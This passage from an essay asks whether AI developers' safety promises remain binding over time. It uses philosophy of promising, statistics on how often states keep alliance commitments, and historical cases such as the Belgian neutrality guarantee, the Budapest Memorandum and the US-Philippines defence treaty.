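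In *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, Shiffrin (2007) likewise rejects the idea that a promise binds only if the recipient believes it. On her view, the promisor transfers to the recipient the right to do otherwise, and people need the power to transfer this right to have close relationships on equal terms.

Suppose the regulator doesn't expect the developer to stop. If it never believed the promise, Scanlon's conditions don't hold, because the developer had no good reason to think it had assured anybody. Scanlon describes a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes he will repay a loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories based on expectation must either deny that such a friend is under an obligation or find another source for it. If the regulator believed the promise at first and lost faith later, Principle F still requires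 the developer to stop unless the regulator consents otherwise, though little remains of the expectation that gave the duty its point. Owens holds that the developer is bound in both cases, since the regulator can doubt that the developer will stop and still have the right to insist that it does. His answer seems better here, because otherwise a developer could free itself from its promises by becoming known for breaking them.

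On either account, forgetting a promise doesn't end the duty to keep it, because the recipient hasn't agreed to end it. On Owens's view, people can break a promise by accident, though they can't make one that way. Forgetting does affect blame. A manager who never saw the promise is less at fault than one who saw it and hid the file, but the company owes the same in both cases.

That assumes a promise can belong to a company. Theories that don't base promising on social convention rely heavily on examples such as offering a friend a lift home. Lewinsohn argues in *By Convention Alone* that they cannot explain two ordinary commercial practices, the transfer of contractual rights and the discharge of debts in bankruptcy. If he is right, these theories may be a poor guide to what happens to a developer's assurance when someone buys the company.

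When a developer makes a promise to the public, the hardest question is who can release it. A government can release the developer from a promise made to that government, but not from one made to a rival or another country. Owens also requires the recipient to accept a promise, though he thinks silence normally counts as acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways of dealing with recipients who can't respond. Hallie Liberto argues that when recipients are absent or not yet identified, acceptance can come after the obligation has begun. Albrecht suggests that a promisor who is already responsible for the recipient can act for them, as parents do for a young child. A developer that acted for the public in this way could release itself, so an elected government would be a safer stand-in. Kyle Fruh holds that an oath has no recipient at all. If a public safety pledge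 is an oath, nobody can release the developer from it, and breaking it wrongs nobody in particular.

Scanlon allows a speaker to avoid the duty by giving a warning when he first speaks, such as "this is my present intention, but of course I may change my mind". A warning given ten years later does not have the same effect.

A government might even want to give up its power to release a developer from a promise. It could ask the developer to promise to stop "even if we later ask you to carry on", because it expects the economic benefits of a new model to tempt it to let the developer continue. Owens gives the similar example of a smoker who asks the only tobacconist in town never to sell him cigarettes again, whatever he says later. He thinks most people would find it hard to say whether the tobacconist wrongs the smoker by giving in. The same doubt would weaken the government's clause just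 when it was needed, unless a third party had to agree to the release.

### Strict and purposive readings

In June 1995 France announced a final series of eight nuclear tests in the South Pacific, all underground. New Zealand went back to the court, arguing that its concern had always been radioactive contamination. The judges dismissed the request by twelve votes to three, according to the United Nations' summary of the court's order, *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995). The 1974 judgment rested on France's undertaking to conduct no more atmospheric tests, so only another atmospheric test could reopen the case.

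Judge Weeramantry dissented. He wrote that New Zealand was complaining of the same damage from the same cause, and that the court would not have considered the dispute over in 1974 if it had known what people now knew about underground explosions. Judge Shahabuddeen sympathised with New Zealand but pointed out that its own original application described a dispute about "atmospheric nuclear tests", and that wording was part of the reason it lost.

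On a strict reading, a promisor owes only what its words require. The best argument is that the promisor agreed to those words and no others. Both sides can also check them, and a promisor that fears its words will be read more broadly over time will promise less or say nothing. A report to the International Law Commission records the view that states should be able to make statements "without feeling constrained by the possibility of having to accept legal commitments". But a promisor can also read its words so strictly that the promise requires almost nothing, as British ministers did in 1867 with their new guarantee of Luxembourg.

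A purposive reading interprets an assurance by what the promisor led the recipient to rely on. Suppose the developer merges two level 2 models and the result scores level 4. The developer can say that it never *trained* anything above level 3. But the government put off its law to avoid having such a model in the world, and it doesn't much care how the developer made it. Nobody writing about AI can foresee every technique, and a company that wrote the assurance alone shouldn't benefit from the gaps. A purposive reading can also help the developer. If the level 3 test no longer measures anything dangerous, the purpose gives no reason to stop, although the words still require it.

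International law resolves doubts about a promise in the promisor's favour because states are sovereign, and others should not lightly assume that they have given up their freedom. Under contract law, courts often do the opposite and read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. Since a developer isn't sovereign and usually writes its assurances without negotiating them, the contract rule seems the fairer place to start. The rule helps interpret unclear words, but it can't add promises the developer didn't make. "Train" can reasonably include merging two models, but no reading of the assurance would stop the developer from selling its chips to someone less careful.

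### What the developer owes and what outsiders should expect

A recipient who wants to complain about a breach needs the fairest reading of the promise, but one who is deciding whether to rely on it needs to guess which reading the developer will adopt. When stopping is expensive, the developer will probably adopt the strict reading. Suppose the plain words of a promise to stop cover 70 per cent of the dangerous models the developer might build, and it would stop in half of those cases. The other 30 per cent are covered only by the promise's purpose, and it would stop in one in ten of those. The chance that it stops is then $0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.1=0.38$, even if the promise obliges it to stop in every case.

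Outsiders can also have good reason to expect something that nobody owes them. A developer that says it can't get enough chips to train a level 4 model before 2030 has promised nothing. But someone who has seen its supply contracts may have better reason to expect restraint than the sentence about level 3 gave.

Years of silence may be statistical evidence that the developer's managers have lost interest, which lowers what outsiders should expect of them without reducing what the company owes. But lower expectations can easily lead to the claim that the company owes less. Officials who no longer count on a promise stop mentioning it, and years later the developer cites their silence as proof that they had let it go. A regulator can prevent this by writing to the developer once a year to say that it still relies on the promise and how it understands the words. The letter would be useful evidence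 of reliance and would make it hard to argue that the regulator had acquiesced. It would also remind someone at the company of the promise.

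## How often states keep their assurances, and whether past conduct predicts it

A regulator who relies on a developer's promise would like to know how often such promises are kept. AI developers haven't been making them long enough to give a useful average. But states have been promising for two centuries to fight for one another or to stay out of one another's wars, and political scientists have counted how often they kept those promises.

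### Counts of alliance promises kept

*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) found that states kept their alliance promises 74.5 per cent of the time between 1816 and 1944. Two studies from the 1980s had found that states joined their allies in war only about a quarter of the time, but those studies counted whether the ally fought, whatever it had promised. The 2000 study compared what each state did with what its treaty required. A state that had promised only neutrality kept its word by staying out, and a state owed nothing if the war fell outside its treaty's terms. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023) gives a later example of such a war. Under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization's pact, the United States had promised help only against communist aggression, so India's attack on Pakistan in 1971 didn't trigger that promise.

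*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) applied much the same rules to wars up to 2003 and found that allies honoured 50 per cent of their commitments. The rate was 66 per cent before 1945 and 22 per cent afterwards. The fall was steeper for defence pacts alone. Storm's figures imply that allies honoured 36 of 59 such commitments before 1945 and 6 of 43 from then on.

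Using updated data, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds estimate in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025) that states fulfilled about two-thirds of their alliances over two hundred years. They too find a lower rate after 1945, particularly for alliances with many members.

| Count | Period | What it covers | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Promises as each treaty defined them | 74.5% |
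| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts only | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence pacts only | 14% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About two centuries | Alliances invoked by war | About 67% |

### Why the counts differ

The difference in the periods studied explains most of the gap between 75 and 50 per cent, since Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rate before 1945 is not far below 75 per cent. The sharp fall in their rate after 1945 is harder to explain, though some of it comes from how they classified cases.

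Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted a state as taking part in a war only if it lost at least 100 soldiers in battle or sent at least 1,000. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, the United States supplied missiles and artillery and escorted supply boats, but this fell below the threshold, so they recorded a violation. The treaty had promised only that each party would "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", and nearly all American bilateral defence treaties of the period use similar words. Storm thinks that the treaty and the official statements around it may well have obliged the United States to use force. But the Americans had kept the obligation vague on purpose, so it is hard to say whether they met it. This is the same dispute between strict and purposive readings, and a researcher has to settle it before counting how often states kept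 their commitments.

Some promises were impossible to keep. When El Salvador and Honduras fought each other in 1969, the United States had the same commitments to both, so it could not have fought for one without fighting against the other. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann still list two American violations, one for each treaty.

Alliances with many members also look less reliable if one member's absence counts as a violation by the whole alliance. Australia and the United States both fought in Korea, but Berkemeier and Fuhrmann recorded their pact with New Zealand as violated because they used an edition of the war data that listed New Zealand as not taking part. Storm points out that a later edition corrects this. Joint promises by AI companies raise the same problem. If each of the sixteen companies at Seoul independently had a 95 per cent chance of keeping its commitments, the chance that all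 sixteen would keep them would be only 44 per cent. A rate for individual promisors is therefore a better guide to a particular company's reliability. Chiba and colleagues estimate reliability both for whole alliances and for individual allies.

A few repeated cases also have a large effect on the rates. In Storm's list of cases since 1945, the Arab League's pact accounts for seven violations. Chiba and colleagues likewise attribute the low rate for large alliances after 1945 to a few closely related cases. Two-thirds, rather than 14 per cent, therefore seems a reasonable starting point for a promise with definite terms.

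### The promises that nobody tested

All these counts exclude promises that were never tested by war. Storm calculates that 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced a qualifying war, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period. NATO is missing because the data cover only wars between states, and its members have invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

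This matters more because wars don't test alliances at random. A government choosing whom to attack will prefer a victim whose allies look likely to stay out of the war. The table shows how this can affect the observed rate among 100 invented alliances.

| | Firm alliances | Doubtful alliances | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of being kept if tested | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
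| Number tested by war | 2 | 17 | 19 |
| Expected number kept | 1.9 | 6.8 | 8.7 |

A researcher would see allies keep 8.7 promises out of 19, or 46 per cent, although the average alliance had a 67.5 per cent chance of holding. Without assumptions about the other 81, the researcher could say very little. If wars test a share $s$ of alliances and allies keep a share $r$ of those, the rate for all alliances lies somewhere between

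$$sr \quad\text{and}\quad sr+(1-s)$$

which here means between 9 and 90 per cent.

The bias may be smaller than this example suggests. Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, argue that the signs of unreliability that provoke disputes also lead alliance members to make concessions instead of risking war. Many doubtful alliances would then avoid war and never be counted as broken. If 15 of the 17 doubtful alliances challenged in the example made concessions, the wars would test two firm alliances and two doubtful ones, and the observed rate would be 67.5 per cent, the same as the true average.

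A promise to stop training if safeguards fall short will come due more often for careless developers than for careful ones. The first tests of such promises could therefore make developers in general look less reliable than they are, even though nobody attacks a developer to find out whether it will stop training.

### What comes before a broken alliance

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states were more likely to break their promises in war if their power or policymaking process had changed since they made them. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break them, which she attributes to the milder consequences they face.

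Most alliances end without a war that triggers their obligations. Leeds and Savun (2006) followed 304 alliances formed between pairs of states from 1816 to 1989 in *Premature Alliance Termination*, a working version of an article published the following year. Of these alliances, 105 ended in violation, 75 in renegotiation of the main obligations, 47 on schedule, and 33 because a member lost its independence to someone other than its ally. The other 44 were still running when the study ended or had given way to a new alliance with the same obligations. Those that ended lasted 9.3 years on average.

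Leeds and Savun then estimated what raises the risk, in any given year, that a surviving alliance will end early through violation or renegotiation:

| Change since the alliance began | Increase in the risk of early termination |
|---|---|
| Either member's share of world power shifts by more than 10% | 88% |
| Either member's political institutions change significantly | 53% |
| The outside threat to either member falls by more than 30% | 62% |

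If the risk were 5 per cent a year, 60 per cent of alliances would survive for ten years. If it rose by 88 per cent, to 9.4 per cent a year, only 37 per cent would. The result for outside threats is less reliable than the other two, because it loses statistical significance when Leeds and Savun use a different threshold. They also found a much larger increase (226 per cent) when a member formed a new alliance elsewhere, but they think this figure is probably misleading, since some states look for new partners because they already intend to leave.

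This analysis treats states that have become stronger the same as those that have become weaker. A stronger state may no longer need its ally, and a weaker one may be unable to help. An AI company that has grown from a small start-up into one of the most valuable in the world since giving an assurance has changed by far more than 10 per cent, so a recipient has good reason to reassess the promise.

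States were 62 per cent less likely to violate an alliance that also covered non-military matters such as trade, perhaps because they would lose those benefits too. Formal ratification made no difference to the likelihood of violation. Alliances with a fixed term were much more likely to end in renegotiation, which suggests that a review date can give a promisor an alternative to breaking its word.

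New rulers may keep or abandon their predecessors' promises. The Soviet government renounced all of Russia's alliances in 1917, but Russia undertook to continue Soviet agreements in 1991. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* examines the relationship between alliances from 1919 to 2001 and changes in the social groups that keep a government in power. These changes were associated with early abandonment of alliances in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies.

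Leeds and Savun likewise found that alliances between democracies were 55 per cent less likely to end in violation. Nieman and Gibler doubt that democracy is the reason. In *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, they argue that reliability depends on a state's strategic surroundings and its opportunities to break its word. A democracy in a safe region may have a good record because keeping its promises has rarely been dangerous. There is similar reason to doubt a developer's record from years when it faced little competition.

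Leeds and Savun treated an alliance that nobody mentioned again as still in force unless it had passed a date by which its members had to renew it, the members had clearly violated it or broken off relations, or a new agreement had replaced it. A violation didn't always end an alliance. Kenya stayed out of the war between its ally Ethiopia and Somalia in 1977–78, and the two governments reaffirmed their defence pact afterwards.

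### Whether observers judge by the record

If changes in power and politics explain so much about broken promises, observers might do well to ignore a promisor's record and study its present circumstances. Several scholars think governments already do this.

Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), studied what diplomats and leaders wrote about one another during three European crises before the First World War. His theory, which draws on psychological research into how people explain behaviour, is that they attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they like to circumstances. A state that stands by its ally therefore gets little credit, because the ally thinks the state had no choice. A state that deserts its ally may get a bad reputation, though the ally won't necessarily expect it to do the same next time. The study's main weakness is that its evidence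 comes from a few crises within a single decade and among the same few powers.

Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) from records of the crises before the Second World War and the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba. Leaders judged a threat's credibility by whether the other side had the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. They seldom based this judgment on whether the other side had backed down before. But officials may not write down what they all take for granted, and past conduct may already have shaped their view of the other side's interests. These crises were also very dangerous, so governments had strong reason to study the current military balance closely.

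Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) against looking for the effects of reputation during crises, because these may occur mostly earlier, when states decide whom to challenge. Using statistics on disputes between states, they found that states that had backed down were more likely to be challenged later. But a state may back down because of a weakness the data don't capture, and that weakness would attract further challenges even if nobody remembered that it had backed down.

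All three works mainly concern resolve, meaning willingness to stand firm in a confrontation. A state can have a reputation for resolve without having one for keeping promises, and vice versa. Douglas Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) is more relevant to assurances. According to *Previous commitments & future promises*, Gibler analysed which pairs of states formed alliances and found that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new alliances. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* also finds that governments consider a possible ally's past conduct alongside their immediate concerns. Neither result proves that other states refused to ally with leaders who had broken promises, since a leader who has broken one alliance may not want another.

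States sometimes ally with partners they know to be unreliable. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* examines how such states hedge against being abandoned. Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* studies how a partner's reliability affects how precise an alliance's terms are and how closely the allies integrate their militaries. A party with a bad record may therefore still reach its next agreement, but on more demanding terms.

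Henry's *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* uses declassified documents on American alliances in Asia and the Pacific to show that allies sometimes welcome American disloyalty to another ally, if they fear a wider war more than the precedent. A government that wants the economic benefits of a new AI model might similarly be relieved when the model's developer breaks a promise to a different government.

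Press's critics seem right that past conduct influences how others treat a state, but this doesn't settle whether relying on it is wise. A record should matter most when the recipient can't observe the promisor's present interests directly. If a recipient thinks that half of all promisors keep their word 90 per cent of the time and half keep it 43 per cent of the time, it should expect a promisor with no record to keep a promise about two-thirds of the time. It should raise that estimate to 75 per cent after seeing the promisor keep one promise, or lower it to 50 per cent after seeing it break one. The recipient should therefore revise its estimate more after a single breach than after a single kept promise, provided that the same kind of people are still in charge and the stakes are similar.

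### Whether reputation belongs to the leader or the state

Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth tested how people judge a country after its leader changes in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018). They ran two survey experiments, one with an abstract scenario and one about a conflict between the United States and Iran. They varied who had been in charge when a country acted in the past, to separate what people inferred about the country from what they inferred about its leader.

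Countries acquired large reputations of their own, and leaders acquired moderate ones. A leader's past mattered more when the leader had more influence over the decision. This is sensible, since a new president changes less where a cabinet and parliament share the decision. A recipient of a company's assurance could likewise give a founder's personal record more weight if the founder can overrule the board.

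Researchers tell the participants in such experiments when a leader has changed, but outsiders may miss a change of control. The experiments also concern resolve, and survey respondents lose nothing if they judge badly.

### Whether power makes an assurance less believable

A state that threatens another must also promise not to attack if the other side gives way, because otherwise the other side gains nothing by complying. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro, argues that greater power makes a threat more believable but can make the assurance less so, because a very strong state has less to fear if it takes the concession and attacks anyway. The paper's experiments, which tested people's responses to hypothetical confrontations, give this argument some support.

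The argument about power applies equally to promises made without coercion, although an assurance attached to a threat is a special case because the recipient already has reason to fear the promisor. The argument also fits Leeds's finding that major powers break more of their alliances. Leeds and Savun's results count partly against it, because alliances between a major and a minor power were 59 per cent less likely to end in violation than those between states of similar rank. They suggest that the major power in such an alliance often gets something besides military help, which it would lose by breaking its word.

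A developer that pulls far ahead of its rivals could be in either position, depending on whether it still needs something a government can withhold, such as contracts or permission to build data centres.

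## Assurances between states that were broken, called in or renewed

In four cases, the surviving evidence is good enough to follow a promise from its first text, through years when nobody needed it, to a test and the argument afterwards. A recipient can learn from these cases how a government came to keep its word and how it interpreted the promise when it was tested, which a count of kept and broken alliances doesn't show.

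### Belgium and Luxembourg

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. In the Treaty of London of 1839, Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia recognised it as independent and "perpetually neutral" and guaranteed the settlement. Each wanted to keep the others out. Britain mainly wanted to keep any other great power, especially France, from holding the ports facing its coast. The treaty did not specify what a guarantor had to do if someone invaded, or whether each had to act when the others would not.

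The guarantee went untested for 31 years. Then France and Prussia went to war in July 1870, and *The Times* printed a draft treaty in which France had earlier proposed to take Belgium with Prussia's help. William Gladstone's government decided not to rely on the old text and in August signed a new treaty with each side, promising to join in defending Belgium if the other invaded. Under these treaties, Britain would take no part in the rest of the war, and the new promise would expire a year after the peace, leaving the 1839 guarantee in force. Both armies stayed out of Belgium.

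This renewal was informative because it committed Britain to a particular act against a particular enemy, which strengthened the promise for that war. But Gladstone weakened it for all later wars by telling the House of Commons that same month that he could not accept that a guarantee binds every party "irrespectively altogether of the particular position" in which it finds itself when the time comes to act.

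Over the next 43 years, France became Britain's partner, and Germany became the power that British governments feared. During a war scare in 1887, a newspaper close to the government printed a letter arguing that Britain could let German troops march through Belgium, and ministers did not contradict it. In 1908 Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, argued in a memorandum that Britain had to defend Belgium even if other guarantors failed to. His superior, Charles Hardinge, agreed that the obligation existed but noted that whether Britain acted on it would depend on its policy at the time. He doubted that Britain would do anything if France crossed Belgium, but thought it probably would if Germany did.

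By late July 1914 a German invasion of Belgium looked likely. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told the king that it was doubtful how far one guarantor had to act if the rest refused, and that the cabinet saw this as a question of policy more than legal obligation. Germany invaded on 4 August, and Britain went to war that night. The invasion won over several ministers who had opposed fighting for France. But the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, had also argued that Britain could not safely let one power dominate the western coast of Europe. Britain kept its promise when doing so also served its interests. Hardinge's note is the best evidence for thinking that interest mattered more, because he wrote it six years before anyone needed an excuse or a justification.

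Germany had inherited Prussia's guarantee and broke it by invading Belgium. In April 1913 its foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, had assured a parliamentary committee that Germany would respect the treaties on Belgian neutrality, although the army's war plan depended on marching through Belgium. On the day of the invasion, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to parliament that Germany was doing wrong and pleaded necessity instead of trying to reinterpret the treaty. He complained to the British ambassador that Britain was going to war over "a scrap of paper".

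In 1867 Napoleon III tried to buy the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg from its ruler, the Dutch king, and Prussia, which kept a garrison there, objected. To prevent a war, the powers agreed that the garrison would leave and that Luxembourg would be neutral under their "collective guarantee". Within weeks Lord Stanley, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that "collective" meant no signatory could be called on to act alone, which he described as a case of "limited liability".

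France and Prussia were the most likely invaders, and both were guarantors. If either invaded, the guarantors could not all act together, and on Stanley's reading the rest would have no duty to act. The guarantee would therefore lapse in the situation it was made for. Prussia, which had agreed to withdraw its troops in return for the guarantee, complained about this reading but could not change it. German soldiers occupied Luxembourg on 2 August 1914, and when the French ambassador raised the matter, Grey referred him to the doctrine of 1867.

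Britain thus honoured one guarantee and ignored the other in the same week, though Germany had invaded both countries. The word "collective" may not explain the difference, because Luxembourg had no coast and almost no army, while Belgium fought and appealed for help. Asquith's letter also shows that ministers could have read the Belgian guarantee in much the same way as the Luxembourg one if they had wanted to. The wording of the Luxembourg guarantee made it easy for Britain not to defend the country, but we can't tell whether Britain would have done so under stricter wording.

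Anyone drafting a joint pledge by AI companies could learn from Stanley. If the pledge doesn't make clear whether each company is still bound when another defaults, the first default gives all the others an argument for doing nothing.

### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. The United States wanted the weapons removed, and Ukraine wanted money, recognition and protection from Russia. Ukraine's parliament voted in November 1994 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the law would take effect only once the nuclear states had given security guarantees in an international legal document, according to *Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026), a legal paper on possible treaty models by Public International Law & Policy Group and White & Case.

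The document they gave, on 5 December 1994, was the Budapest Memorandum. Belenkina and Zsámboki, in *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*, set out its six points. Russia, Britain and the United States each undertook to:

1. respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders;
2. refrain from the threat or use of force against it;
3. refrain from economic coercion;
4. seek immediate help from the United Nations Security Council if Ukraine became a victim of aggression, or of a threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
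5. not use nuclear weapons against it, except in response to an attack;
6. consult if a question arose about these commitments.

Belarus and Kazakhstan received identical memoranda. The fourth point is ambiguous, because the phrase about nuclear weapons may limit the whole clause or only its second half. Mathers (2025), in *Ukraine peace deal will hinge on security guarantees*, reads it as limiting the whole clause, so that nothing in the text dealt with a conventional attack. She also recalls Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, saying after the deal that nobody would raise an eyebrow if Russia went into Crimea the next day.

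The Americans had insisted on "assurances" in English, but the Russian and Ukrainian texts are equally authentic, and both use words that mean "guarantees". Hoffman's *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* recounts that in January 1994 American officials had already read a statement into the negotiating record that "guarantee", wherever it appeared in the other languages, carried the weaker English sense. The negotiators therefore knew which meaning applied, but a Ukrainian citizen who read the memorandum in Ukrainian had no way to know. RUSI's *From Budapest Memorandum to Ukraine Compact*, a commentary by the Ukrainian analyst Hanna Shelest, describes an element of self-deception among many in Ukraine.

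Russia invaded twenty years after giving the Budapest assurances. In December 2009, as an arms treaty between Russia and the United States expired, the two governments jointly confirmed that the assurances remained in effect. Two years later, Mathers reports, Vladimir Putin told Bill Clinton that Russia's leaders didn't consider themselves bound by the agreement. Clinton didn't reveal this until 2023, so for over a decade the public knew about the reaffirmation but not the private disavowal.

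In April 2013, Belarus complained that American sanctions were economic coercion, which its own memorandum ruled out. The American embassy in Minsk replied publicly that the memorandum was not legally binding, but that the United States took its political commitments seriously and the sanctions were consistent with them. Ukraine's memorandum had the same text, so the reply also showed Ukraine, less than a year before Russia seized Crimea, that the United States did not consider its assurances legally binding.

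In February 2014 Ukraine's president fled after mass protests, and Russian troops seized Crimea. On any fair reading, the seizure broke the first two points. Russia disputed this. Putin suggested in March that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, with which Russia had signed nothing. That argument would free a state from its promises whenever the recipient changed government, but the law on changed circumstances is much stricter. In 2016 his foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but that leaves out most of the text. The full-scale invasion of 2022 was an unmistakable breach of both points.

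Ukrainians also complain that the United States and Britain let them down. This is a separate charge from the one against Russia, since neither government attacked Ukraine and both owed it much less. They met Ukraine's foreign minister in Paris in March 2014 under the consultation clause, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, did not attend. They also took the matter to the Security Council, where Russia vetoed a resolution that month and another in February 2022. On a strict reading they kept their promise, which was to seek help from a body where Russia had a veto. Just before the 2022 invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine was calling for consultations for the fourth time, and Hoffman notes that none followed.

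They look worse if the assurances are read according to their purpose. CISAC reports that when Ukrainian negotiators asked what would happen if Russia broke its word, American officials answered that the United States would take action, though it would not send troops. Neither side discussed what that action would be, because neither foresaw the invasions. By that standard, the well over $100 billion in American aid by the end of 2024 seems to fulfil the assurance, even if CISAC thinks it should have been larger. The response in 2014 looks much worse. Western governments imposed sanctions and helped with training and supplies, but the Obama administration refused to send lethal weapons. Ukraine had given up a nuclear arsenal and could reasonably have expected more.

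The memorandum's other recipients were Belarus and Kazakhstan. Hoffman reports that in 2023 the Belarusian defence minister justified hosting Russian nuclear weapons by claiming that the guarantees given to Belarus had not been fulfilled. Kazakhstan has never officially named Russia as a violator, perhaps because it shares a border of over 7,600 kilometres with Russia and exports most of its oil through Russian pipelines. Hoffman concludes that governments should stop using such assurances to persuade states to disarm. That seems right when the most likely attacker is one of the states that gave the assurances. But Belarus's complaint is weak evidence about how well the assurances worked, because Belarus had not been invaded and the complaint suited a government that had already moved closer to Moscow.

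### What Ukraine has asked for since

Ukraine has tried to correct the faults of the Budapest Memorandum through bilateral security agreements, of which RUSI counted 28 by January 2025. The memorandum required the parties only to consult, while these agreements require consultation within 24 hours of a Ukrainian request after a new Russian attack, followed by "swift and sustained" assistance. But each partner helps within its means and as appropriate, and the agreements are not treaties. Governments chose a non-treaty form because it was quicker and opponents in parliament couldn't block it, but it also makes it easier for the next president or prime minister to withdraw.

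The peace plan under discussion in November 2025 was a step backwards. As Mathers describes it, Ukraine would receive unspecified "reliable" guarantees but accept a limit on its armed forces and a ban on NATO troops on its soil. Early in 2026, Zelensky and the leaders of France and Britain signed a declaration of intent to send a multinational force to Ukraine after the war. The European governments have not decided who would contribute troops or what they would do if Russia broke a ceasefire, according to Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026).

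American negotiators told Ukrainian and European officials in Berlin on 19 November 2026 that Trump was ready to consider a guarantee modelled on NATO's Article 5, under which allies treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The Kyiv Independent reports that they privately ruled out American troops or bases in Ukraine. Zelensky has told allies he doesn't understand what the commitment would mean without them. He wants the terms in writing and wants them to last "forever, or at least for decades".

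The talks seemed to advance at the end of November. Enikos' *Ζελένσκι* (2026), a Greek news report, reproduces a post in which Zelensky described the first discussion in Kyiv with the commander of American forces in Europe about specific provisions that both the American and European sides had confirmed. On 4 December, after another meeting with American envoys, the five largest European military powers, the EU, NATO and Ukraine announced that they had reviewed progress on guarantees and were ready for peace talks. They called on Russia to agree to a date, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation* (2026). So in early December 2026 there were draft provisions, but no guarantee in force and no date for talks with Russia.

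Russia's role in shaping the terms is the most worrying feature for Ukraine. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said in November that any guarantee would have to be acceptable to Moscow. This could bring back Lord Stanley's problem. According to drafts from the failed talks of spring 2022, which *The New York Times* published in 2024, Russia wanted to be one of the guarantors and to require all of them to agree before they responded to an attack. Russia could then have invaded Ukraine and vetoed the guarantors' response.

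The legal paper by the Public International Law & Policy Group and White & Case recommends a treaty that would require an immediate response to an attack on Ukraine. It advises against the "constitutional processes" wording of American treaties in Asia because this would create uncertainty and delay. It also suggests a clause letting foreign forces use Ukrainian facilities. Both recommendations draw partly on a comparison of treaties such as the one between the United States and the Philippines.

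### The United States and the Philippines

In the Mutual Defense Treaty of 30 August 1951, each party promises to act, following its constitutional processes, if the other suffers an armed attack in the Pacific. This covers attacks on a party's home territory, on Pacific islands under its jurisdiction, and on its armed forces, public vessels or aircraft in the Pacific. The treaty runs indefinitely, but either party may end it with a year's notice.

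The Philippines wanted protection from a revived Japan, which had occupied it during the Second World War. The United States wanted the Philippines to accept a lenient peace treaty with Japan, which both countries signed nine days after the defense treaty, along with most of the other Allies. The Philippines' fear of Japan faded, and it came to worry instead about China, with which it disputes islands, reefs and fishing grounds in the South China Sea. The defense treaty did not mention that sea by name, so it was unclear whether the sea was part of "the Pacific" and whether islands that the Philippines claimed only after 1951 counted as being under its jurisdiction.

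Secretary of State Cyrus Vance answered the first question in a diplomatic letter in 1979, as did the American ambassador in Manila in 1999. American leaders were much less willing to answer it in public. China occupied Mischief Reef in 1995 and took control of Scarborough Shoal in 2012, each time without a battle, and the United States didn't treat either action as triggering the treaty. In Manila in 2014, Barack Obama called the American commitment "ironclad" but avoided promising to defend the disputed areas. The United States was deliberately vague because a clear promise might have encouraged the Philippines to take risks and drawn the United States into a war over a reef.

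American troops had meanwhile left the Philippines. Its Senate voted in 1991 to reject a new lease on the large naval base at Subic Bay, and the last ships sailed in 1992. Later agreements brought American forces back on rotation. The Independent News' *PH marks 75th anniversary of Mutual Defense Treaty with US* (2026) describes two of them, one on visiting forces and another giving access to designated Philippine military sites. President Rodrigo Duterte gave notice in 2020 to cancel the visiting forces agreement, but then changed his mind. Foreign forces can serve as security for a promise only as long as the recipient still wants them there.

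In December 2018 the Philippine defence secretary, Delfin Lorenzana, called for a review of the treaty, partly because its coverage was unclear. The following March, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in Manila that the South China Sea is part of the Pacific, and that an armed attack on Philippine forces, aircraft or public vessels there would trigger the treaty. This did not fully satisfy Lorenzana, who said he worried less about a lack of reassurance than about a war his country did not want. In 2023 the two governments issued guidelines adding that the treaty covers coast guards and applies to attacks "anywhere in the South China Sea".

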